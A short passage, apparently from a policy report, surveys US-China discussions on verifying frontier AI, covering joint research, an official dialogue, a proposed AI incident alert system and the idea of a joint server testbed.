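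Researchers in the United States and China are discussing this kind of work. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western authors, consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. They conclude that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, and wants scientists from Europe and Singapore to take part. Their involvement could help in practice, because a testbed in a third country might avoid some of the problems that American export controls would cause for one in China.

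The governments have moved more slowly. After a summit in Beijing, they agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, and recommends that each country make progress on safety separately, in parallel. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the next day that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. IFP wants the US to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures too. A joint test on a few servers would be a modest agenda item, and neither side would have to agree to any limits first.
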